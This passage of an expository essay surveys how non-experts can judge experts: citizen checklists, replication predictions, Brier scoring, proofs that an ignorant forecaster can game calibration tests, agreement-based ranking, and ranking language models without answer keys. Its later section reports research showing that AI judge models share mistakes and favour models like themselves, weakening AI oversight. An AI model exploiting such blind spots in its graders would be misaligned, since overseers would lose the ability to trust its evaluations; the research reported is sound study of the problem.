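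A novice can still learn from a biased expert if he knows the direction of the bias. Suppose a surgeon who is paid by the operation recommends surgery to 95% of the patients who need it and 60% of those who don't. His recommendation has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 in favor of the patient needing surgery. But he advises against surgery for 5% of those who need it and 40% of those who don't, so that advice has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favor of the patient not needing it. Hardy made the same point about the archbishop. A salesman can exploit this inference by talking a customer out of the most expensive television and then selling her an extended warranty.

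### A checklist for citizens

Anderson combines most of these signs into a checklist. She wants to show that a democracy can base its policies on science that most voters can't assess, provided they can assess the scientists. Voters should ask about four things:

- **Expertise.** Anderson ranks people from laypeople at the bottom, through those with a science degree and those with a doctorate in another field, to active researchers in the field and finally its leaders. A statistician who comments on another field's statistics ranks above other outsiders.
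- **Honesty.** Conflicts of interest count against a scientist, and so do plagiarism, fabricated data and a habit of misrepresenting opponents.
- **Epistemic responsibility.** A responsible scientist answers objections, shares data and submits to peer review before going to the press. She doesn't promote crackpot theories in other fields, such as the claim that HIV does not cause AIDS.
- **Consensus.** Voters should look at literature reviews, surveys of experts and reports from bodies like the National Academy of Sciences. If there is no consensus, they should suspend judgment. Once there is, they should accept it even if a few scientists dissent.

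Anderson applies the checklist to global warming and concludes that it is easy for anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web.

Global warming is a convenient example because researchers had already surveyed climate scientists and reviewed the literature before she wrote, which nobody has done for most questions. In the first months of an epidemic, there may be no consensus about a new vaccine, and a parent who has to decide this week can't suspend judgment for long. Some of the other checks are also harder than they sound. Most people who left school at eighteen have never had to tell a fair survey of experts from a slanted one, or find out whether a scientist has fabricated data. They could rely on other people to do this, but then they have to decide whom to trust.

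Anderson also grants that American public opinion on global warming lagged well behind the scientific consensus. She attributes this partly to misleading media reports and to people mixing mainly with those who agree with them. If her checklist is as easy to use as she says, many people were either not using it or not using it honestly.

Novices using the checklist would have rightly doubted Wakefield, who had credentials and a paper in a leading journal but never had a consensus behind him. They would also have wrongly doubted Wegener, a climate scientist who contradicted most geologists about geology. Voters can reasonably accept that kind of error because most lone dissenters are wrong. But the checklist is a poor tool for finding breakthroughs, which often start as the opinion of a few people whom most of their field thinks mistaken.

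### How well laypeople judge research

In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Suzanne Hoogeveen, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers (2020) gave 233 people without a PhD in psychology short, plain descriptions of 27 well-known findings and asked them to predict which would replicate. Other researchers had already repeated all 27 studies and got the same result for 14. Participants who read only the descriptions guessed right 59% of the time.

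A second group also saw the Bayes factor for each original study, which measures how strongly its data supported the hypothesis, with a label such as "moderate evidence". They were right 67% of the time. Both groups did better than the 52% they would have scored by predicting that every study would replicate. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*, participants were too optimistic about replication but could still tell the better findings from the worse.

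The crowd was most reliable when it largely agreed. In a synopsis for the blog Bayesian Spectacles, the three psychologists report that participants were fairly united in expecting ten of the findings to replicate, and nine did. They were also fairly united in doubting four others, none of which replicated. They were split on the remaining 13, of which five replicated.

This is encouraging, but it is mostly evidence about people using their own opinions of a subject, which Goldman's novice doesn't have. Participants could compare a surprising finding about human behaviour with what they knew about people, and they would probably do much worse with particle physics. The Bayes factor comes closer to an indirect sign, because participants had to take somebody else's word for it, and it does seem to have helped, but nobody had an interest in giving them a misleading one.

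Marcoci and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, asked 88 people with little experience of evaluating social science, and 98 with more, to predict whether 100 claims from early research on the pandemic would replicate. Participants read each paper, made a private estimate, discussed it with a group and then revised it. The researchers scored the predictions against 29 good replications. Beginners correctly classified 69% of the claims these replications tested and the experienced participants 61%, but the difference in the two groups' average accuracy was not statistically significant.

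Professional researchers have a mixed record at predicting whether findings will hold up when retested. Marcoci and colleagues report that experts in four earlier projects bet on whether 103 published findings would replicate, and the market prices were right 73% of the time. In another project, on 22 tests of established theories in new settings, experts got only half right. When cancer researchers predicted the results of five repeated mouse experiments, none of which replicated, they were right 30% of the time.

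Marcoci and colleagues conclude that both of their groups had some ability to do better than chance, which they set at 50%. That bar may be too low. Of the 29 claims, 19 replicated, so anyone who predicted that all of them would replicate would have scored 66%. The beginners beat that score by about one claim, and the experienced participants fell below it.

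## The case for judging by results

A novice who can't assess an astronomer's methods can still find out whether her predictions come true. In Goldman's example, anyone in Santa Fe can check on the day whether the predicted eclipse happens. If an astronomer keeps predicting the dates of eclipses correctly, people who know no astronomy can infer that she has a method they lack, without learning what it is.

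Goldman adds that many experts answer questions on which a lucky guess is very unlikely. A doctor, for example, has to choose among tens of thousands of medicines. Suppose a good doctor finds the one right drug out of 1,000 half the time, while a guesser finds it once in 1,000 attempts. A single success then has a likelihood ratio of 500 in favour of the doctor being good. If an expert gets yes/no questions right 90% of the time and a guesser 50%, each correct answer has a ratio of only 1.8, so it would take eleven in a row to provide as much evidence.

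The novice still has to rule out other explanations. Many patients get better whatever the doctor does, so Goldman counts a treatment as a success only if the patient recovers faster than untreated patients do. The number of people guessing also matters. If 1,024 people each call ten coin tosses, at least one will probably get all ten right or come very close.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that he can't predict Garry Kasparov's next move. He can only guess the best move he can find himself, and he would guess the same move if an ordinary grandmaster were playing. But he still believes that Kasparov is the better player, and he can test this belief by predicting that Kasparov will probably win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport is confident that they will arrive, even though he can't predict a single turn.

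The visitor has to know that his friend wants to get him to the airport, plans well enough and knows the city. If they end up at a railway station instead, he can't tell whether the friend got lost or had something else in mind. Anyone who judges by results needs to know what counts as success. The rules define it in chess, as do the answer keys in the benchmarks developers use to compare AI models. It is less clear what a management consultant was supposed to achieve.

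### Scoring forecasts

Many experts give probabilities, which a single outcome can't refute. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting. For a forecast q, the penalty is

(q − o)²,

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's score is her average penalty, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Someone who says 50% every day scores 0.25 whatever happens.

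If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so a forecaster does best by reporting what she believes. This isn't true of every scoring rule. If the penalty were the distance between q and o, someone who believed the chance of rain was 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so, but only 0.30 for claiming to be certain of rain.

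The first term depends on how hard the question is. It is 0.21 for an event with a 70% chance and about 0.01 for one with a 99% chance. A forecaster in a desert can therefore get an excellent score by saying every day that it almost certainly won't rain. In *Track Records*, the philosopher Alice Huang points out that a top scientist may have a worse record than her colleagues because she attempts only the hardest questions. To compare two people fairly, a judge should score them on the same questions.

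Forecasting tournaments judge people by the accuracy of their predictions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected political experts' predictions over many years and found them disappointing on average. He and Barbara Mellers then led the Good Judgment Project, which entered volunteers in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The volunteers assigned probabilities to possible world events, and the organisers used Brier scores to measure how close those probabilities came to the outcomes. The best forecasters in one year stayed well ahead of the others the next year.

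If the first year's leaders had only been lucky, they would have fallen back to the average on the new questions, as the winners of a coin-tossing contest would. The project also put its best forecasters into teams together, which probably accounts for some of their later lead. But the tournament is still good evidence that some people forecast better than others, and that a judge with no knowledge of world affairs can identify them by keeping score. Most of the questions were ones that events would settle within about a year.

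### How an ignorant forecaster can pass

A Brier score is useful for comparing forecasters, but someone with only one forecaster may want a pass mark that shows whether he knows anything. Economists have found that such a mark is very hard to set if the forecaster is determined to pass.

An obvious test is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for other probabilities. Anyone who knew the true probabilities would almost certainly pass in the long run. But Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass too, whatever the weather does (Luciano Pomatto, *Testable forecasts*, 2021).

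The ignorant forecaster has to choose his forecasts partly at random. If he followed a fixed rule, it might happen to rain whenever the rule gave less than 50% and stay dry whenever it gave more, and he would be badly calibrated. If he picks at random between, say, 49% and 51%, the weather can't be systematically opposite to his choice, because the draw has nothing to do with the weather. By tracking which forecasts have been too high or too low, he can choose pairs of numbers that reduce his errors.

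Alvaro Sandroni, first alone and later with Wojciech Olszewski, showed that the problem extends beyond calibration to every test that gives its verdict in a finite time and is unlikely to fail a true expert, whatever the true probabilities are. If a true expert always has at least a 95% chance of passing such a test, an ignorant forecaster can give himself at least a 95% chance too.

The proof treats the test as a game between a forecaster and an opponent. In one version, the opponent sets the true probabilities and tells them to the forecaster, who reports them and passes at least 95% of the time, because the test rarely fails anyone who knows the truth. In the other, the forecaster must commit himself before the opponent chooses. The minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, implies that he can do just as well if he is allowed to randomise. He knows nothing about what the opponent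 will choose, so a forecaster ignorant of the true probabilities can also pass at least 95% of the time.

Pomatto gives a simple example of how a strategic forecaster can pass a test. Suppose the test covers ten days, each wet or dry, which makes 1,024 possible sequences. The tester's benchmark gives each sequence a probability of 1/1,024. The forecaster announces his own probability for every sequence in advance, and passes if he gave the sequence that occurs a higher probability than the benchmark did.

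A forecaster who knows nothing can pick one sequence at random, declare it impossible, and divide its probability equally among the rest. Each of the other 1,023 sequences now has a probability of 1/1,023, which is slightly more than 1/1,024. He fails only if the sequence he ruled out is the one that occurs, so his chance of passing is

1 − 2^(−10) = 1,023/1,024,

or over 99.9%. With n days it is 1 − 2^(−n), so he becomes more likely to pass as the test gets longer. His forecast is useless to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because it puts the chance of rain tomorrow at either 49.95% or 50.05%.

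The tester could instead require the forecaster to give the actual outcome at least 20 times the probability that the benchmark gave it. If the benchmark is correct, he has at most a one in 20 chance of passing, however he randomises his forecasts. But this stricter test would also fail many genuine experts. Where the chance of rain really is close to 50%, an expert who says so will never beat the benchmark by that margin.

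Few quacks are likely to be doing any of this. Finding a strategy that is sure to pass a more complicated test could take an enormous amount of calculation, and some economists have avoided the problem by assuming that the charlatan has limited computing power. But the results show that passing a test isn't good evidence of knowledge when the forecaster can say anything he likes and only wants to pass.

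### Comparing two forecasters

Goldman's novice has two experts to choose between, which makes the task easier. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) state in the abstract of *Comparative Testing of Experts* that a simple test can always identify which of two experts knows the true probabilities. The tester needs no prior knowledge of these probabilities, and she can make the test as precise as she likes within some fixed time.

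The test uses the likelihood ratio between the two forecasters. After each event, the tester divides the probability one forecaster gave to what happened by the probability the other gave, and multiplies the results together. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of experts*, explain that if the test doesn't identify the informed expert, the ignorant one's forecasts must have been close to hers. In that case, the novice loses little by following the wrong person.

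A rival who knows the true probabilities is harder for a charlatan to beat than a benchmark is. Whatever forecasts he makes, even if he randomises or reacts to hers, the ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 to 1 in his favour.

In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) propose another comparison, called cross-calibration. The tester checks each expert's calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. Suppose it rains on half the days in a town, and Brown says 50% every day. Adams says 90% on half of the days and 10% on the others, and it rains at those rates. Both would pass an ordinary calibration test. But on the days when Adams says 90% and Brown says 50%, it rains 90% of the time, so Brown fails the cross-calibration test. A true expert will always pass this test whatever the others do, and false experts will fail it in all but a small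 set of cases.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's result assumes that one of the two experts is informed. If neither is, the likelihood ratio will still favour one of them, and a novice could easily mistake the less ignorant forecaster for an expert. Feinberg and Stewart found a version of their test that several false experts can't all manipulate at once, even if no true expert is present, but it rejects some true experts.

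Kavaler and Smorodinsky add that a test that never identifies the wrong expert must sometimes be inconclusive, unless the two experts disagree about which outcomes are possible. That is a problem for a juror, who can't wait for a clearer result as a newspaper editor can.

### Limiting what a forecaster may say

Pomatto takes a different approach, which works with a single forecaster. The tester accepts only forecasts that fit a "paradigm", a set of theories about how the events come about. For example, she might know that a coin has a fixed chance of landing heads, but not what that chance is. The forecaster then cannot declare a single sequence impossible and leave the rest almost unchanged, because no coin with a fixed chance behaves like that.

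The tester compares the forecaster with an imaginary observer who starts by treating every possible chance of heads as equally likely and learns from each toss. The forecaster passes if he gave the actual sequence a higher probability than the observer did. Suppose 70 of the first 100 tosses land heads. An expert who said 70% gave that sequence about nine times the observer's probability. A charlatan who picks a number at random passes if it is between about 60% and 79%, so he has a 19% chance. After 10,000 tosses with 7,000 heads, his number must be within about 1.4 percentage points of 70%, and his chance falls to about 3%.

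Pomatto proves that a paradigm is testable if and only if there is an observer whose forecasts are far from those of every theory in it. Many standard statistical models meet this condition. A paradigm doesn't meet it if its theories all stay close to a single baseline, or if they disagree only about the first event. A test of this kind therefore can't reliably distinguish two experts who agree about everything except one election.

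Someone has to decide which theories to allow, and a novice is poorly placed to do that. Pomatto concedes that a tester who gets this wrong risks rejecting informed forecasters outright. The risk is especially serious for anyone looking for breakthroughs. If the geologists of Wegener's time had considered only theories with fixed continents, they would have excluded his before any evidence came in.

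A tester could avoid a strict impossibility result by starting with her own probabilities for the various theories. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) shows that, under general conditions, she can expect to separate informed experts from uninformed ones. Her test sometimes rejects informed experts, but only when she would quickly have learned the true probabilities herself.

### How many results it takes

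A likelihood ratio can separate two forecasters quickly or very slowly, depending on how much they disagree. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70% every day. One forecaster says 70% and her rival says 50%. Each wet day multiplies the ratio in her favour by 0.7 ÷ 0.5, or 1.4, and each dry day multiplies it by 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. Since wet days are more common, she gradually pulls ahead. If the true chance is p and the rival says q, the number of days she needs, on average, to reach 20 to 1 is about

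ln 20 ÷ [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.5, this comes to about 36 days. But if the rival says 72%, each wet day counts slightly in his favour, and she needs about 3,060 days.

| Rival's forecast | Results needed | With one result a day | With one result a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 | 5 weeks | 9 years |
| 60% | 139 | 4½ months | 35 years |
| 65% | 532 | 1½ years | 133 years |
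| 72% | 3,060 | 8 years | 765 years |

Brier scores are no quicker at telling apart forecasters whose accuracy is similar. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.2100, and one who says 72% can expect 0.2104.

Small differences in skill matter more to someone choosing a surgeon than to someone planning a picnic. Suppose a good surgeon loses 3% of her patients in a certain operation and an average one loses 5%. On average, the good surgeon would have to perform about 610 operations before her results favoured a death rate of 3% over one of 5% by 20 to 1. That might take her several years, and the calculation assumes that her patients are no sicker than anyone else's. If the best surgeons get the hardest cases, their death rates may be no lower than average.

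### When experts copy the leaders

Experts can read track records too, and they may change their own opinions to match whoever has the best record so far. Huang simulated what happens when they do, under favorable conditions. Her simulated experts all work on the same problem and can see one another's complete, correctly scored records.

Agents try to work out how often a coin lands heads. There are six possible answers, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. In each round, every agent tosses the coin once and updates its beliefs. Some agents make larger random errors than others in updating, so they learn less from the same evidence. Each agent also predicts each toss, and its track record is the average Brier score of its predictions.

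Huang compared two versions of the model. In the baseline version, agents rank one another by track record but form their beliefs from their own tosses alone. In the testimony version, each agent also learns the average belief of the agents with the best records, though not the tosses behind it, and combines that average with its own belief. Some agents listen only to the top 5% and others to the whole top half, and they differ in how much weight they give the average.

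She ran each version for 100 rounds and averaged the results over 600 runs. She measured how accurate the agents' beliefs about the coin were. She also measured the community's meta-expertise, which she defined as the correlation between an agent's accuracy and how much the other agents look to that agent.

Both were lower when agents copied the leaders, and meta-expertise was much lower. In the early rounds, some agents lead because they have been lucky. When others move toward these agents, they spread mistakes that the record is still too short to expose. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and one agent says 60% while another says 40%. The wrong agent will be ahead 40% of the time after one toss, 32% after five tosses, and only about 7% after 51.

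Longer records don't solve the problem, because by the time they accumulate, the agents hold similar opinions. Huang remarks that if the true chance is 0.7, a series of predictions will hardly distinguish an agent who believes 0.7 from one who believes 0.72. Telling that pair of forecasters apart took about 3,060 days. Huang grants that finding the best agent matters less once they nearly agree. But their shared opinion is, on average, less accurate than what they would have believed if they had ignored one another.

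Huang tested two remedies. In the "more patience" version, agents don't listen to anyone for the first 50 rounds. When they start listening in round 51, the community is as good at recognising its best members as in the baseline version, and its accuracy improves greatly. Its meta-expertise then declines as opinions converge, but stays better than in the original testimony version. In the "less monopoly" version, half of the agents choose whom to listen to at random. This also improves both measures, but accuracy improves much less because some agents listen to poor forecasters.

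Both remedies are hard to put into practice. Waiting is hard when each result requires a long experiment, and a researcher who ignores a prominent colleague's findings may have trouble getting published. Reducing monopoly requires some scientists to take advice from people with poor records for the good of the community, even though each would do better by listening to the leaders.

The simulated agents also use track records rather badly. They rank one another by average score from the first round, although a sensible judge would put almost no weight on a record of three tosses. In the baseline version, where nobody copies, track records identify the most accurate agents well. So the model is better evidence against acting on short records than against track records in general. It also suggests that a novice who trusts whichever scientists their colleagues admire may be misled, since the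 colleagues may be following someone who was lucky early on. Huang suggests that something like this may have happened in psychology research on priming, where striking early results shaped later work before other researchers failed to replicate some of them. She calls the parallel imperfect.

Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman reached a more favourable result. Huang describes their model as very similar to hers. Its agents estimate a quantity partly from their own evidence and partly from one another. After each round, the agents learn the truth, and those whose estimates were accurate become more likely to consult the same colleagues again. Eventually, the most reliable agents study the evidence for themselves, and the unreliable ones consult them.

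Huang thinks their model does better for several reasons. Each success changes an agent's habits only slightly, so agents consult one another almost at random for a long time, and an early lucky streak does little harm. The agents learn only about the colleagues they consulted, so they can't all rush to the same leader. Unlike Huang's agents, they can also change how many colleagues they listen to. She suspects real scientists fall somewhere between the two models.

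The philosopher Igor Douven and the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte tried a similar method with real people's judgments in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust* (2026). They used data from 376 Americans who had given probabilities for 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true, and turned each person into a simulated agent. In each round, an agent compared its judgment of a claim with another agent's, learned whether the claim was true, and became more likely to consult whichever of the two had scored better. After 1,000 rounds of a typical run, the correlation between how often others consulted an agent and its overall share of correct answers was about 0.81. Agents found the best members faster when they pooled their experience into a public reputation.

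A difference between the models may explain why this seems to conflict with Huang's finding that public records do harm. Douven and Kriegeskorte's agents never change their own answers, so mistakes can't spread between agents and the differences between them never shrink. This makes their model closer to Huang's baseline, in which agents judge one another without copying. They also report that agents did better by consulting others than they would have alone. But the simulation credits an agent with the better of its own and its informant's judgments after the truth is known, so even an informant chosen at random would appear to help.

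### When there are enough results

A novice can rely on results mainly when a field produces many checkable outcomes, and produces them before he has to decide. A weather forecaster's predictions can be checked every day. An economist who predicts recessions may see only a handful in her career, which is too few to show whether she is better than a moderately good rival. Some discoveries, such as Wegener's moving continents, produce no checkable result for decades.

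In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010) design a test in which an expert must name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An expert who knows the true process passes, and an uninformed one can't manipulate the test, provided the tester allows only theories that someone could learn from data. A patient or a minister could informally ask an expert for such a date. If it falls after the decision is due, even a good expert's results will come too late to help.

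A judge who stops testing too early can reject a genuine expert. Kavaler and Smorodinsky point out that an expert may have the right kind of model but need data to estimate its parameters, so her first forecasts could be poor and her later ones excellent. Kavaler and Smorodinsky therefore prefer tests that depend only on long-run forecasts, though they admit that a test that never ends is impractical.

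When the important results will come too late, a judge can score the candidates on related questions whose answers will be known sooner. Huang notes that past success in making electric cars might count as evidence of future success in developing electric helicopters. This is often the best evidence available, but relying on it means assuming that the same skill produces both results. Someone who forecasts next year's elections well may be no better than anyone else at forecasting the politics of 2060, and the people relying on her won't find out until then.

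## The case for judging by agreement when no answers are known

A radiologist may not find out for years whether she read a scan correctly, and nobody will ever establish that a magistrate passed the right sentence. A novice therefore can't score either of them against known answers. But if several people judge the same cases, he can compare their answers with one another, and under some conditions that is enough to identify who judges better.

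### Why accurate judges agree more

Two people who answer the same yes/no questions agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they are right with probabilities p and q and their mistakes are independent, their rate of agreement is the same as the grade a judge gives when he uses his own answers as the key:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Take three judges: Ann is right 90% of the time, Ben 70% and Cara 60%.

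| Pair | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 63% | 3% | 66% |
| Ann and Cara | 54% | 4% | 58% |
| Ben and Cara | 42% | 12% | 54% |

On average, Ann agrees with the other two 62% of the time, Ben 60% and Cara 56%. Ranking them by agreement gives the correct order, although the 30-point gap in accuracy between Ann and Cara shrinks to a 6-point gap in agreement.

The gap depends on how accurate the others are. If two candidates differ in accuracy by d, their rates of agreement with a third person who is right with probability r differ by d(2r − 1). The better candidate's lead shrinks by only a fifth if the third person is right 90% of the time, but it disappears if that person is guessing. Peer reviewers would be hard to rank this way because they often disagree about the same manuscript.

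With three judges, a novice can work out how accurate each one is. Doubling a pair's agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.32 for Ann and Ben, 0.16 for Ann and Cara, and 0.08 for Ben and Cara. Multiplying the two numbers that involve Ann, dividing by the third, and taking the square root gives 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. But three judges who were right 10%, 30% and 40% of the time would agree with one another as often as Ann, Ben and Cara do, so the novice needs some other reason to believe that the judges are mostly better than chance.

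Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, define a person's decision similarity as their average agreement with everyone else. They prove that if errors are independent and the rest of the pool is right more than half the time on average, the more accurate of two people has the higher expected similarity. They then tested this on four sets of real decisions whose answers had since become known.

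| Task | Judges | Cases | Correlation between similarity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding breast cancer on mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Finding melanoma in images of skin | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Forecasting world events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Saying which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

The correlation may be lowest for mammograms partly because only 27 of the 155 women had cancer. A radiologist who called nearly everyone healthy would agree with her colleagues most of the time while missing most of the cancers.

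About 20 to 30 decisions were enough to pick out the better judges, because a large pool serves almost as an answer key. If 70% of the pool gets each question right, a judge agrees with 70% of the others when she is right and 30% when she is wrong, so her similarity to the others closely follows her actual score on those questions.

The method relies on the majority being right. Kurvers and colleagues found that similarity did not identify the people who were right on cases that most people got wrong.

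### Agreeing with yourself

A novice with only one expert has nobody to compare her with, but he can check whether she agrees with herself. In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), Weiss and Shanteau argue that an expert must be able to tell different cases apart and must treat similar cases alike. They combine these into the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio:

discrimination between different cases ÷ inconsistency on repeated cases.

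To calculate the ratio, the novice shows the expert each case at least twice. Suppose a doctor rates three patients' risk of heart failure from 0 to 100, and sees each file again a month later without recognising it. She gives the first patient 18 and then 22, the second 48 and 52, and the third 78 and 82. The variance (the "mean square" in standard statistics) is 1,800 between patients and 8 between repeated ratings of the same patient, so her ratio is 225. A second doctor gives 30 and 50, 40 and 60, and 50 and 70. Both of his variances are 200, so his ratio is 1, which is roughly what random ratings would give.

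The first doctor may still be wrong about every patient. Her ratio would be the same if she had rated the healthiest patient 80 and the sickest 20, and it could be just as high if she had rated them by height. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, therefore describe a high ratio as necessary but not sufficient for good performance.

They tested the ratio on tasks with known answers. Twelve experienced golfers putted at a target from several distances, and the ratio was calculated using only how far each ball rolled, not where the target was. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.68 with the golfers' accuracy. For 20 students doing mental arithmetic, the correlation was 0.46. But ranking people by how close they came to the group's average answer worked better on both tasks, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.70. A golfer who hits every putt a foot too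 far has an excellent ratio, and only a comparison with other golfers reveals the error.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but many people think it is Philadelphia, because Philadelphia is large and famous. On a question like this, both a majority vote and decision similarity favour the people who are wrong.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people to answer a yes-or-no question and also to predict what share of others will say yes. The "surprisingly popular" rule then picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

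They illustrate it with a simple model in which everyone knows that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would if it weren't, but nobody knows for certain whether it is. In the model, people start at even odds and treat their own hunch as evidence. By Bayes's rule, someone whose hunch is yes should think it 60% likely that Philadelphia is the capital and predict that 78% of people will say yes. Someone whose hunch is no should think it 20% likely and predict 66%.

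Philadelphia isn't the capital, so 60% say yes, and the average prediction is about 73%. "Yes" wins the vote, but "no" gets 40% when people expected about 27%, so the rule picks "no". If Philadelphia had been the capital, 90% would have said yes against an average prediction of about 77%, and the rule would have picked "yes". The rule works in both cases because people's predictions fall between the two possible results, so the true answer always gets more votes than predicted.

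Weighting votes by confidence doesn't reliably solve the problem. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions that have the same votes and confidence levels but opposite correct answers, so no method that uses only votes and confidence can get both right.

In tests on 490 questions, their rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It did best on state capitals, with 48% fewer errors, and less well on general knowledge, with 14% fewer. The questions about art prices show why a majority of experts can do worse than its individual members. The average professional had a 30% chance of correctly judging a $100,000 artwork to be expensive, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Every professional knows that most art is cheap, and a majority vote counts that same fact once for each of them.

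The rule can't supply evidence that nobody has. It also requires people to predict reasonably well how others will answer, which is easier for a question about state capitals than for an obscure one about geology.

### Language models that rank one another

Developers can easily give hundreds of AI models the same questions, but getting experts to write the correct answers is slow and expensive. Several researchers have therefore tried to rank language models by agreement. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) adapted the surprisingly popular rule by calculating what each model's answer implied about the others' answers, and found that this version did no better than a majority vote.

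In *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues (2024) compare models three at a time. They use each model to judge the other two, favoring the one whose answers are closer to the judge's own. If two of these judgments go against the same model, they rank it the worst of the three. They repeat this with different triplets to rank any number of models.

They also work out when the method is certain to succeed. Suppose the best model is right 90% of the time and the next best 80%. Both must be right on at least 70% of questions, because the best is wrong on only 10%. If two models never give the same wrong answer, a third model that is right less than 70% of the time can't match either of them that often, so both will vote against it. If two models can give the same wrong answer on up to 15% of questions, the third must be right less than 55% of the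 time for the guarantee to hold. These limits assume the worst case, and the method often works even when they aren't met.

The researchers used the method to rank 40 models by their summaries of 3,000 news articles. Its ranking scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for a method that treated the models' most common phrases as the correct answer. The "true" ranking came from comparing the models' summaries with reference summaries, so these scores are weak evidence of which summaries a reader would prefer. In a small test with human raters, the method correctly picked the best and worst of four chatbots but swapped the middle two.

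It did very poorly on simulated questions with few possible answers, such as yes or no, where two wrong models have to agree. In the simulation that showed this, even the best model was right only half the time, so the pool as a whole was no better than chance. The result therefore need not contradict Kurvers and colleagues, whose method works on yes/no questions.

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, used agreement to choose models that could grade an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They compared smaller models against two commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A smaller model passed if, on at least four of seven measures, its rankings of the coach's responses were not detectably further from the commercial models' rankings than those were from each other. Two of the three smaller models passed, each on six measures.

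This was an undemanding standard. The two commercial models gave the same correctness score to only 44% of responses, and no dental hygiene expert had graded any of the responses. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that judges can agree and still be inaccurate, and they intend the procedure only to narrow down the candidates before experts look at them.

Better evidence came by accident, when the length limit cut off 35 of the coach's responses. Nearly all of them had trailed off into repeated, unrelated or invented text, a fault anyone can see. Four of the five judge models marked these responses down heavily for relevance, but the fifth, the candidate that had failed the agreement test, barely did. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the two yardsticks, rated them slightly more complete than the intact responses.

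### Shared mistakes look like accuracy

All methods that compare judges with one another are vulnerable to shared mistakes. Suppose a copy of Cara replaces Ben. The two Caras always agree with each other and agree with Ann 58% of the time. Each Cara's average agreement is 79% and Ann's is 58%, so Ann now ranks last. The formula that recovered Ann's accuracy of 90% now gives an accuracy of 58% for her and 100% for each Cara. Goldman's guru would benefit in the same way from disciples who repeated his opinions.

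Milder dependence among judges weakens this method less. In simulations where judges partly followed an opinion leader, Kurvers and colleagues found that judges who agreed more with the others still tended to be more accurate, though the link was weaker. But they warn that the method can fail if some groups of judges share more errors than others, as models from the same developer might.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far language models share mistakes. Accurate models agree often just because they are usually right, so the researchers subtract the agreement they would expect from accuracy alone:

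(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes/no questions would be expected to agree 82% of the time if their errors were independent. If they agree 91% of the time, they score 0.5. The full measure also accounts for how confident the models are and, on multiple-choice questions, whether they choose the same wrong answer.

The researchers compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Question difficulty explained little of this. Some of the shared mistakes may have been correct answers that good models would all give, marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

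Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. Even after adjusting for accuracy, they found that all nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a smaller model from its own family as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate.

A novice can't easily correct for this, because the expected agreement depends on how accurate the models are, and he needs an answer key to know that. He could measure their shared mistakes on questions with known answers and assume the pattern is the same on the rest. That assumption is least safe on questions nobody can check, which are the ones he most wants help with.

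### The lone pioneer

A pioneer is in the same position as Ann among the Caras. In a hypothetical field with 100 yes/no questions, everyone is right 90% of the time on 80 routine ones, and their errors are independent. On the other 20, one researcher has worked out the right answers and everyone else has learned the same wrong ones. She is right on 92% of all the questions and her colleagues on 72%. But her colleagues agree with one another about 86% of the time and with her only 66%.

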